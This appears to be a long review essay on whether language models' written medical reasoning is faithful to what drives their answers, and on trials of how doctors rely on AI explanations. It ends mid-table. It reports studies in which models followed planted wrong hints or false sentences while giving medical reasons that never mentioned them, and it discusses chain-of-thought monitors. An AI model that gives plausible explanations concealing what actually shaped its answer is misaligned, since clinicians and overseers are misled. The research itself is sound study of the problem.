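In the hip surgery case, the labelled answer gave the petechiae as the reason for ranking a blood clot below fat embolism. That reason may have driven the diagnosis, in which case the model would have diagnosed a clot if it had written "petechiae are common with clots" instead. It may also misdescribe what drove the diagnosis, for example if the prompt mentioned that a colleague suspected fat embolism and the model repeated the suggestion. Or the model may have identified fat embolism at once and added the petechiae afterwards as a justification, which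 a doctor can still check against the patient.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, "unfaithful" if it also misdescribes what did, and "post-hoc useful" if it helps a reader despite not driving the answer. These categories don't fit every case, because reasoning can drive an answer and still omit a colleague's suggestion that shaped it. In their review of rubrics, Jiang and colleagues argue that faithfulness should be scored separately, since a model's response can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning played no part in producing the answer.

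### Where the tests come from

The reasoning r drives the answer a to the extent that changing r, while keeping the case x the same, changes p(a | x, r). Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting reasoning short, rewording it or deleting steps. Some models gave the right final answer even when their steps contained errors.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on questions where it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the position.

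The medical studies adapt these two designs and add a third, in which researchers change a fact in the case and check whether the reasoning and the answer change with it. The third design is the hardest to interpret because the model also writes new reasoning r for the new case x. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or the new reasoning may have led to the same answer.

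### Changing a fact in the question

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these audits, with 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 generated answers. Eleven of the models have downloadable weights and 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The other three are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose acetazolamide, the correct option. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose acetazolamide again.

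For their main measure, they changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), or replaced a word for severity with its opposite. They then checked whether the new reasoning reflected the edit and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edited questions and the 11 models whose reasoning they had stored.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
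| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning reflected the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not reflect the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 72.9%. The figure was between 68% and 96% for nine of the 11 models. It was lower for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (50.9%) and for Meditron-7B (25.6%), mostly because their answers changed more often without any mention of the edit. These two models account for nearly half of the 16.6%.

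To check whether the reasoning reflected an edit, a simple program searched for the new word or, for negated findings, any negation. It rarely missed a real mention, but about half of the mentions it counted were false positives. When a language model judged by meaning instead, the headline figure was 74.3%, so the counting method hardly changed the result.

It is less clear what the figure shows about the reasoning, because a model that keeps its answer after such an edit is usually correct. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and the paper reports that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, including questions that a reviewer found ambiguous. The clinicians agreed on a clear "no shift" in only 60.4%, and about a quarter of the sample had merely gained an irrelevant sentence. But they never both thought that the right answer had clearly changed. Even in the mountain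 sickness example, acetazolamide is arguably still the best option, since doctors also use it to treat the chronic form.

The argument therefore depends on whether the reasoning should have mentioned the edit. Xu and colleagues hold that faithful reasoning should reflect a clinical change even if the answer stays the same. That seems right for a negated symptom, but roughly three-fifths of the edits changed only age or sex, judging by how often each kind of edit could be applied. If a question asks which nerve a broken arm has damaged, the answer is the same at 25 and at 75, and a good explanation needn't mention the patient's age.

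The mountain sickness text contradicts the question, which is worse than leaving something out. The 72.9% figure includes both contradictions like this one and omissions that don't matter, and the paper doesn't report how many there were of each. The figure is good evidence that these models' reasoning often fails to reflect changes in a case, but it doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

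### Changing the reasoning

In a more direct test, Xu and colleagues edited the reasoning and left the question unchanged. They cut the text short, deleted a step, altered a number, swapped two neighbouring steps or inserted a harmless sentence, then had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. OpenBioLLM-8B lost the most, 4.1 points.

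Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, as the MedGemma results on exam questions showed. The share of answers that changed, given in the paper's appendix, is a better measure of influence. The table shows this share for six of the models and includes two edits to the question for comparison.

| Model | Reasoning cut short | One step deleted | Harmless sentence added to reasoning | Sentence removed from question | Irrelevant sentence added to question |
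| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 22% | 15% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 15% | 3% | 35% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 16% | 41% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 6% | 3% | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 1% | 34% | 19% |
| Med42-8B | 23% | 12% | 5% | 42% | 26% |

For Qwen2.5-14B, cutting the reasoning short changed 17% of answers, while adding a harmless sentence changed 1%, which suggests that the missing text had influenced some answers. For Llama, adding a harmless sentence changed 16% of answers, so much of the effect of the other edits may be instability. Removing a sentence from the question had a larger effect than any edit to the reasoning, though an irrelevant addition to the question also changed many answers. These models seem to depend more on the case than on their written reasoning, but calling that reasoning "decorative" overstates the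 result.

The edits were also mild. The paper's overview describes one edit as replacing a "decisive token", but according to the appendix, the program picked a number at random and shifted it by between −3 and +7. Few diagnoses depend on such a number. None of the edits inserted a false medical claim, such as that petechiae indicate a clot. When an edit cut the reasoning in half, the model still had the question, so it could write the missing half again and use it.

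The third test removed the reasoning altogether. Across nine models, direct answering was as accurate as step-by-step reasoning or slightly better, with a median difference of 0.4 points. This fits the accuracy results described earlier, but it does not show whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. Some of the results suggest that models do. Llama lost 12.1 points when it reasoned and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7. Unless formatting or marking caused those losses, the reasoning must have changed many answers for the worse.

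Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a similar test to newer models. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. On 486 MedQA exam questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer 1.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's answer 4.0% of the time. Even when Claude received the question with only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave the same answer 88.9% of the time.

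One would expect a low rate from a strong model that can see the question, whether or not it used its reasoning the first time. The published description of the method also includes no step for removing the sentence that names the diagnosis. If "the most likely diagnosis is cholesterol embolization syndrome" remains, deleting an earlier remark about a blood count will seldom change the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty consider another objection, that a model may have several lines of reasoning that are each sufficient. They argue that with k independent lines, at most 1/k of the steps could be necessary, so GPT-5.4's rate of 0.1% on film reviews would imply an absurd 1,000 lines. But two lines are enough to bring the rate to zero. If petechiae suggest fat embolism, and confusion and low oxygen after a fracture also suggest it, then removing either line of reasoning does not change the diagnosis.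 This kind of redundancy is usual in well-written exam questions and present in many patients.

Some models had much higher rates on the same exam questions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.6%. Gemini's rate may not be evidence of real reasoning, because its recorded accuracy was only 41.6%, while another study found 89% for the same model on a sample from the same exam set. Basu and Chakraborty maintain that Gemini reached wrong conclusions and that their program read them correctly, but their own experience with news classification is a reason for doubt. On that task, a program that misread Claude's answers had put Claude's accuracy at 27% and its rate at 73%. After the program was corrected, the accuracy was 86% and the rate was 3.5%.

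### Hiding the evidence a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* by Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The prompt was a small template that required up to five steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question, followed by the final answer. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and ran the model again. About 10% of these removals changed the answer.

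The experiment redacted single facts from the question, and the model wrote new reasoning each time. Jiang and colleagues describe this as redacting reasoning steps one at a time, and Afolabi and colleagues present it as a test of whether the reasoning is causal, but it shows only how much the answer depends on single facts in the case. An answer could come entirely from the written reasoning and still stay the same when one fact is removed.

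The printed example shows how easily a redaction can leave the same information elsewhere in the text. A six-month-old boy has light skin, silver hair, recurrent bacterial infections and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes, which together suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome. The first redaction removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections.

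Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they take as a sign of rationalisation after the fact. Their table shows the opposite. They compared the share of removals that spoiled a right answer with the share that rescued a wrong one, but the models had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Multiplying each rate by the number of questions it applies to gives the effect on accuracy:

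| Model | Right at first | Spoiled by a removal | Wrong at first | Rescued by a removal | Net loss per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 8 | 31% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 11% | 14 | 14% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 11 | 22% | 5.6 |

These losses agree with the 2-, 8- and 5-point falls in accuracy in the paper's table. The text gives a 1-point fall for Claude, apparently by mistake. On balance, hiding the evidence a model had quoted made it less accurate, as one would hope. The rescue rates also come from only 8 to 14 questions per model.

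Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used much the same method in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* and drew a more surprising conclusion. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions in labelled fields for the reasoning, the key factors, the answer and the model's confidence. The researchers removed each of five cited concepts from the question in turn and calculated

faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited

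The average score was 0.233, so fewer than a quarter of the concepts appeared to matter. The average was 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones, a difference that was statistically significant for five of the six models. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

A simpler explanation is that the models assigned lower probability to their wrong answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. If it is given the same question twice, its two answers will differ about 10% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). For a second model that is split 60 to 40, they will differ 48% of the time. The second model would score as much more faithful on the paper's measure, even though nothing had been removed. The study has no control that repeated the same question with nothing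 removed, and its scores were higher on questions where a model's answers varied more between runs.

In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini cites "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept. The concept counts as causal because removing it changed the answer. But the term doesn't appear in the case as printed, so its removal can't explain the change. The model's answer was evidently unstable, since it also changed for one of three rewordings of the same case.

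Easy questions may lower the score too, because they often contain several clues that are each enough to support the diagnosis. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. A doctor would also keep a diagnosis after losing one of four good clues, and that wouldn't mean the doctor's reasons were invented.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured faithfulness differently in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, using mathematics and questions that combine several facts. They mapped which earlier steps logically support each later step, then estimated how strongly the model's prediction of a step depended on the earlier ones:

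unfaithful share = dependence on steps that give no logical support / total dependence on earlier steps

This was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. More uncertain answers were less faithful, whereas in the study by Bolla and colleagues, less consistent answers appeared more faithful. The tasks differ, so this isn't a refutation, but it adds to the suspicion that the medical score partly measures instability. The finding that right answers are less faithful than wrong ones shouldn't carry much weight until someone replicates it with a control.

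### Wrong hints

There is much better evidence that models misdescribe what drove an answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". GPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13%, respectively. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while GPT-5's and Gemini's never did.

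The models had only two to four sentences to explain their answers, and the program that checked for mentions of the hint looked only for certain phrases containing the word "hint", so it may have missed a few acknowledgements. Even so, the explanations gave medical reasons for answers that the models would mostly not have given without the hint. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

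The same researchers repeated the 2023 test of position, using three solved examples in which the answer was always B. The pattern had almost no effect, and the models picked B in at most 2% of the cases where it was wrong. At least one weakness of the older models has therefore become much smaller, although three examples are a fairly weak influence toward B.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared reasoning models' chains of thought with their visible responses in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added a false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave invented clinical evidence for that option. For 1,153 of the questions, a judge model checked whether the chain of thought and the visible response each mentioned the sentence.

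| Model | False sentence | Chose the false option | Visible response didn't mention the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | Assertion | 73% | 73% |
| | Evidence | 63% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertion | 62% | 93% |
| | Evidence | 43% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | Assertion | 49% | 87% |
| | Evidence | 21% | 52% |

A bare assertion misled every model more than invented evidence did, and the visible responses mentioned it less often. In the two models that expose their chains of thought, the chains mentioned the false sentence far more often than the responses did, and only 2% to 19% left it out. GPT-5.4 hides its chain of thought, so a doctor who uses it sees only the response, the kind of text that omitted the false sentence most often.

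The effect also depended on who made the assertion. GPT-5.4's probability of choosing the false option rose by 71 percentage points when the sentence cited an authority and by 4 when it came from the patient. A diagnosis copied from an old referral letter would presumably act more like the authority, and the completed template might not reveal this influence unless it had a field for it.

### Reasoning that carries the wrong answer

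Linzmayer and Elhadad also ran the most direct test of whether written reasoning can drive an answer. They selected 40 chains of thought in which the distilled DeepSeek-R1 had chosen the false option without mentioning the false sentence. They cut each chain at regular points, attached the text before each cut to the original question without the false sentence, and had the model finish 30 times from each point.

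The only remaining trace of the false sentence was in the reasoning, and the probability of the false option rose as more of that reasoning was included. It typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the chain for invented evidence, and about 72% of the way through for bare assertions. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the model should have gone back to its usual answers. The written text therefore passed the error on to the answer, even though it never mentioned the source.

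So a chain of thought can produce the answer and still mislead a reader. The argument would look complete, and nothing in it would show that a planted sentence had distorted it.

The experiment covers only one model of modest size, and only chains in which the false sentence had made a clear difference. It also lacks a comparison with chains from undisturbed questions, where the probability of the final answer might also rise late, because a chain that has nearly stated its conclusion will lead to that conclusion. The early rise with invented evidence is harder to dismiss, and it is the best evidence in these studies against the view that written medical reasoning has no effect on the answer.

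The chains were also useful to a reader. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1 mini look for corrupted answers, meaning those influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. When it read gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, with a description of what to look for, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers and falsely flagged 5% of clean ones. With visible responses, it caught at most 32%. The researchers had written the description after studying the same data, so the figures are probably optimistic. Without the description, GPT-4.1 mini caught 46% of the corrupted answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's chain.

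### Whether chain of thought explains anything

Barez and colleagues make the general case against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model. They set four conditions for such an explanation: each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and it should follow proper standards of argument. The last is not strictly required, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

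A model can give a plausible but false account of how it reached an answer. Researchers who traced the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Its answer was correct and the method it described is valid, but the description left out part of what it had done.

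Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 40% (14 of 35 papers). They conclude that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation, though they would keep using it for communication and monitoring.

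Defenders of chain-of-thought explanations say the usual tests are too strict. Zaman and Srivastava caution that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful. A short explanation can't list everything that influenced a model, but what it does include can still be correct. Barez and colleagues don't expect a chain of thought to describe every internal computation, though they argue that a hint that changes the diagnosis is too important to leave out.

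Others defend chain of thought as a way to supervise models, which requires only that it reveal problems often enough. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite work in which monitors did well when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and badly when the influence was subtle. That could explain the discouraging results on medical exam questions, since strong models can answer most of them without writing anything, making the written reasoning mostly unnecessary. It might be needed for a patient whose diagnosis requires combining a dozen results over several days, but all the medical experiments here used multiple-choice questions.

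Much of the dispute comes from using "explanation" in two senses. An explanation can be a claim about medicine, such as that petechiae make a clot less likely, which a doctor can check without knowing how the model works. It can also be a claim about the model, such as that it ranked the clot lower because of the petechiae, which a doctor cannot check by reading the rationale. The critics have shown that the second kind of claim is unreliable. The medical claims can still be true and useful, and false statements in GPT-4's rationales were a warning sign of wrong answers whether or not those statements caused the errors.

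This defence fails when something outside the medical argument led to the diagnosis. If a model has taken a diagnosis from a referral letter and generated plausible reasons for it, every written step may be correct and the diagnosis still wrong. To catch the error, the doctor would have to notice what the steps leave out.

### What this means for labelled steps

None of these medical studies directly tested templates by comparing the faithfulness of labelled and free steps on the same cases. Liu and colleagues varied whether the prompt prescribed a format for the steps, but not on medical cases. The prompts in the studies by Afolabi and Bolla resemble templates, with required fields for reasons, quotations or key factors, so labelled fields evidently don't guarantee that each cited fact affects the answer. It is unknown whether free reasoning would have done better or worse.

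Two studies changed the prompt to try to give the written reasoning more influence on the answer. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B that the final answer letter must follow from the steps they had written, and that they should revise the reasoning if it didn't. In another version, the models had to identify irrelevant details before answering, which is close to adding a step to a template. Neither prompt made the answers noticeably more likely to change after clinical edits while staying the same after harmless ones.

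Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the tone of film reviews and explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but the share that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A prompt to go through the key indicators one by one raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Judging film reviews is very different from diagnosis, but the second result shows that a prompt's wording can make a model depend more on its steps and that this dependence can lower accuracy.

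The transplanted chains show that earlier text can lead a model to a particular answer, which is a reason to keep the differential before the diagnosis. In a reasoning model, though, the labelled steps are normally part of the visible response, which omits much more than the chain of thought does. A hospital that wants to know what shaped a diagnosis would learn more from access to the chain of thought than from adding another heading to the template.

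A template could ask for some of the missing information, with a field for any diagnosis that the prompt, the notes or the referring doctor had already suggested. The doctor using the model would then see the suggestion, but the model could still follow it, as Claude did with hints it acknowledged.

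## Whether doctors decide better when shown the steps

Suppose the labelled answer in the hip surgery case had ranked a blood clot in the lungs first. It could have accurately cited the recent surgery, the sudden breathlessness and the low oxygen. To reject the diagnosis, a doctor would have to notice that the answer left out the petechiae. A well-organised case presentation may make this kind of mistake harder to catch, because doctors associate that format with a colleague who has thought the case through.

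Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting wrong output from an automated system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. In a position paper, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that displaying a chain of thought adds to the risk. They say it reads like a person thinking, and a reader who already believes that AI outperforms doctors may rely on it instead of weighing the evidence themselves. They would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, though they concede that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference.

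Supporters of templates expect doctors who see the steps to follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often. Critics expect them to follow both more often. A trial can distinguish between these predictions only if it reports results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz, but the researchers removed the options so that the radiologists had to write their own diagnoses.

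One group worked without help. The others also saw text by GPT-4, which gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The table shows how accurate the advice was and how much each group gained over the group without help, with 95% intervals.

| Advice | Radiologists | Accuracy of the advice | Gain in points |
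| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points better (3.2 to 16.3) than those who saw the list. All three groups found the advice about equally helpful, so asking doctors which format they prefer would not have identified the best one.

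The step-by-step text was closer to free chain of thought than to a template. Spitzer and colleagues describe it as a detailed account of how the model reached its diagnosis, and mention no required headings or order. The list was more structured, with a fixed length, a ranking and a short justification for each entry, and it did worse. But a typical template has the model list several candidates and then argue for one. No group in the trial saw that combination.

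### Why a list might invite more reliance

Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following the advice if the radiologist's diagnosis matched the one in the advice, or the first entry when the advice was a list. They also judged whether each explanation was correct, and the ranges in the table cover advice with both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
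| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

The list group followed wrong advice at least twice as often as the others. The researchers suggest that a list of named options narrows what a doctor considers. They cite 1978 research on fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong, and argue that listing more options creates a stronger illusion of completeness. If so, a missing disease may be harder to notice in a list of five than the hip surgery example suggested. A single line of reasoning doesn't appear to cover the alternatives, so a doctor who finds a weak step can still consider any other disease.

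A ranked list of diagnoses may also give a doctor less to check than a full argument. It is hard to fault "pulmonary embolism" followed by a phrase about recent surgery, but a doctor can see whether an argument for the same diagnosis accounts for the petechiae. This would favour a template that includes evidence against each candidate over one that includes only a ranking.

The figures give weaker support to the idea that radiologists caught errors by checking the reasoning. They followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with a diagnosis alone (25.0% to 30.6%). Checking the steps should also have made them more doubtful when the explanation was faulty, but they followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time with an incorrect explanation and 90.8% of the time with a correct one. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the images and ignored the mistakes in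 the text, which would be good judgement but wouldn't depend on the steps.

The rates for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differ between formats. A radiologist who independently made the same mistake as GPT-4 counts as having followed its advice. If the list happened to be wrong on cases where doctors tend to make the same mistake anyway, its rate would be high even if nobody had relied on it.

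### Whether the format caused the gain

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A radiologist who always copied its step-by-step answer would have scored 80%, and one who always copied the first entry on its list would have scored 65%. That 15-point gap is larger than the 9.7-point difference between the two groups, so the lower accuracy of the lists' first entries could explain the whole difference.

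The comparison with a diagnosis alone is closer, because the step-by-step advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the bare diagnosis in 15. Radiologists followed right advice about 90% of the time. They followed a wrong bare diagnosis at least a quarter of the time, so they were right at most 75% of the time when it was wrong. Each case makes up 5 percentage points of accuracy, so the one extra case with right advice would account for between 0.8 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points that separated the groups.

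Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect with a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. The comparison with the list may still be unfair because, unless stated otherwise, they counted a list as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in it, and in three cases the right disease was second.

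The researchers also separately analyzed the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The paper's sentence reporting the results is garbled, but doctors' accuracy appears to have been 77.6% without help, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The reasoning had no significant advantage in these cases.

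This result is weaker evidence against showing doctors the reasoning than it appears. The percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4's advice was almost certainly right in all of them. The subset therefore shows that the format matters little when both the advice and the explanation are correct. It can't show whether seeing the reasoning helps a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis, which is the main reason for displaying it.

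The estimated gain also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. It was 15.1 points over no help after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, but 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1) after adjustment for decision time and the length of the advice and answers. In the second analysis, the list group did 4.8 points worse than the group without help. Adjusting for time may remove part of a real effect, because a format could work by making doctors think for longer. Length is also hard to separate from format, because the bare diagnoses averaged 63 words and the reasoning averaged 189.

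The study used only 20 cases, a limitation that recruiting more radiologists wouldn't fix. GPT-4 appears to have written one text per case in each format, with a randomness setting that allows different answers on another run, so a second set of texts could have been right and wrong on different cases. The researchers report consistent results from a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases, but it could only use the texts they had.

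The model was also old, as the radiologists took part in late 2025 but read output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may suit a more accurate model better, because following the first entry would then do less harm.

### Why average accuracy can hide over-reliance

Let q be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that doctors follow and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. Let c be the probability that a doctor who rejects wrong advice finds the right diagnosis. If doctors who reject right advice are always wrong, then

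accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w) × c

In a hypothetical case, a model is right 95% of the time, and doctors who reject its wrong advice reach the right diagnosis half the time (c = 50%). If doctors shown a plain format follow 85% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, their accuracy is 82.5%. If a more persuasive format leads them to follow 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, their accuracy rises to 86.3%, although they accept more than twice as many of the model's errors.

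The more accurate the model, the more a persuasive format can raise doctors' average accuracy in a trial, because doctors who are persuaded will usually be adopting a correct answer. A hospital may accept that doctors follow some wrong answers in exchange for higher average accuracy, but the steps were supposed to help doctors catch those mistakes. Because a good model makes few mistakes, researchers who want to study over-reliance usually insert some deliberately.

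### Planted errors and trained doctors

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians on six vignettes in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from Pakistan that *NEJM AI* published in 2026. The physicians had 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Half received accurate recommendations for every case, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

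The physicians with some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. Those with accurate recommendations scored 84.9%, and their first choice was right in 90.5% of cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with accurate advice. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on them. The loss would be larger among physicians who had read the advice.

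*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that wasn't in the vignette.

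A physician could have caught this error by comparing the recommendation with the case, as with the inhaler finding that GPT-4 made up. In the trial, physicians who had some training and could consult the vignette still did worse when the advice contained errors of this kind. Since all of them had been trained, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm.

Under the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, each physician had to list three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. The physicians were thus filling in a template, which didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced the harm, but no group answered without the template, so there is no comparison to test this. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points and most other items earned one point each, so the score mainly reflects whether the diagnosis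 was right.

Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was right but kept its format the same, so the trial didn't test whether giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis makes it harder to reject. For that, they would have needed another group that saw the same wrong diagnoses without any reasons.

### Explanations that point to the flaw

An older trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), did compare wrong advice with and without an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI and six with it, and the researchers had deliberately biased the AI model in three of the six.

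| AI predictions | Change from 73.0% baseline, no explanation | Change with an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have had no benefit, or they may have undone more than half of the harm.

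University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The model's explanations were heatmaps, coloured overlays on the chest X-ray that mark the areas it relied on most. They highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

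A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not its medical meaning, so the clinician has to work out that a coloured collarbone means the model is responding to age. Written reasoning should be easier to check in that respect, because a step could state "the patient is over 80, so pneumonia is likely", which a doctor can dispute at once. But a heatmap is computed from the model, whereas a language model with the same bias might write about fever and cough without mentioning age, just as models often left out the wrong hints they had followed.

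The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that more faithful reasoning would solve the problem. These explanations pointed at the flaw, but they prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy that clinicians had without them. Lack and colleagues note more generally that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer doesn't ensure that the reader rejects it.

Two other image studies suggest that explanations often add little accuracy beyond the advice itself. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% accuracy with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians saw explanations based on the features dermatologists look for. They were no more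 accurate than with unexplained AI support, but they trusted the system and their own diagnoses more. The explanations in this second study are more like a clinical template because they used the doctors' own terms.

### Whether reasons make an error harder to reject

The most direct sign that doctors decide better when shown the steps comes from a study of citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, saw the system's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their minds.

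Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. What they did with wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | A source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
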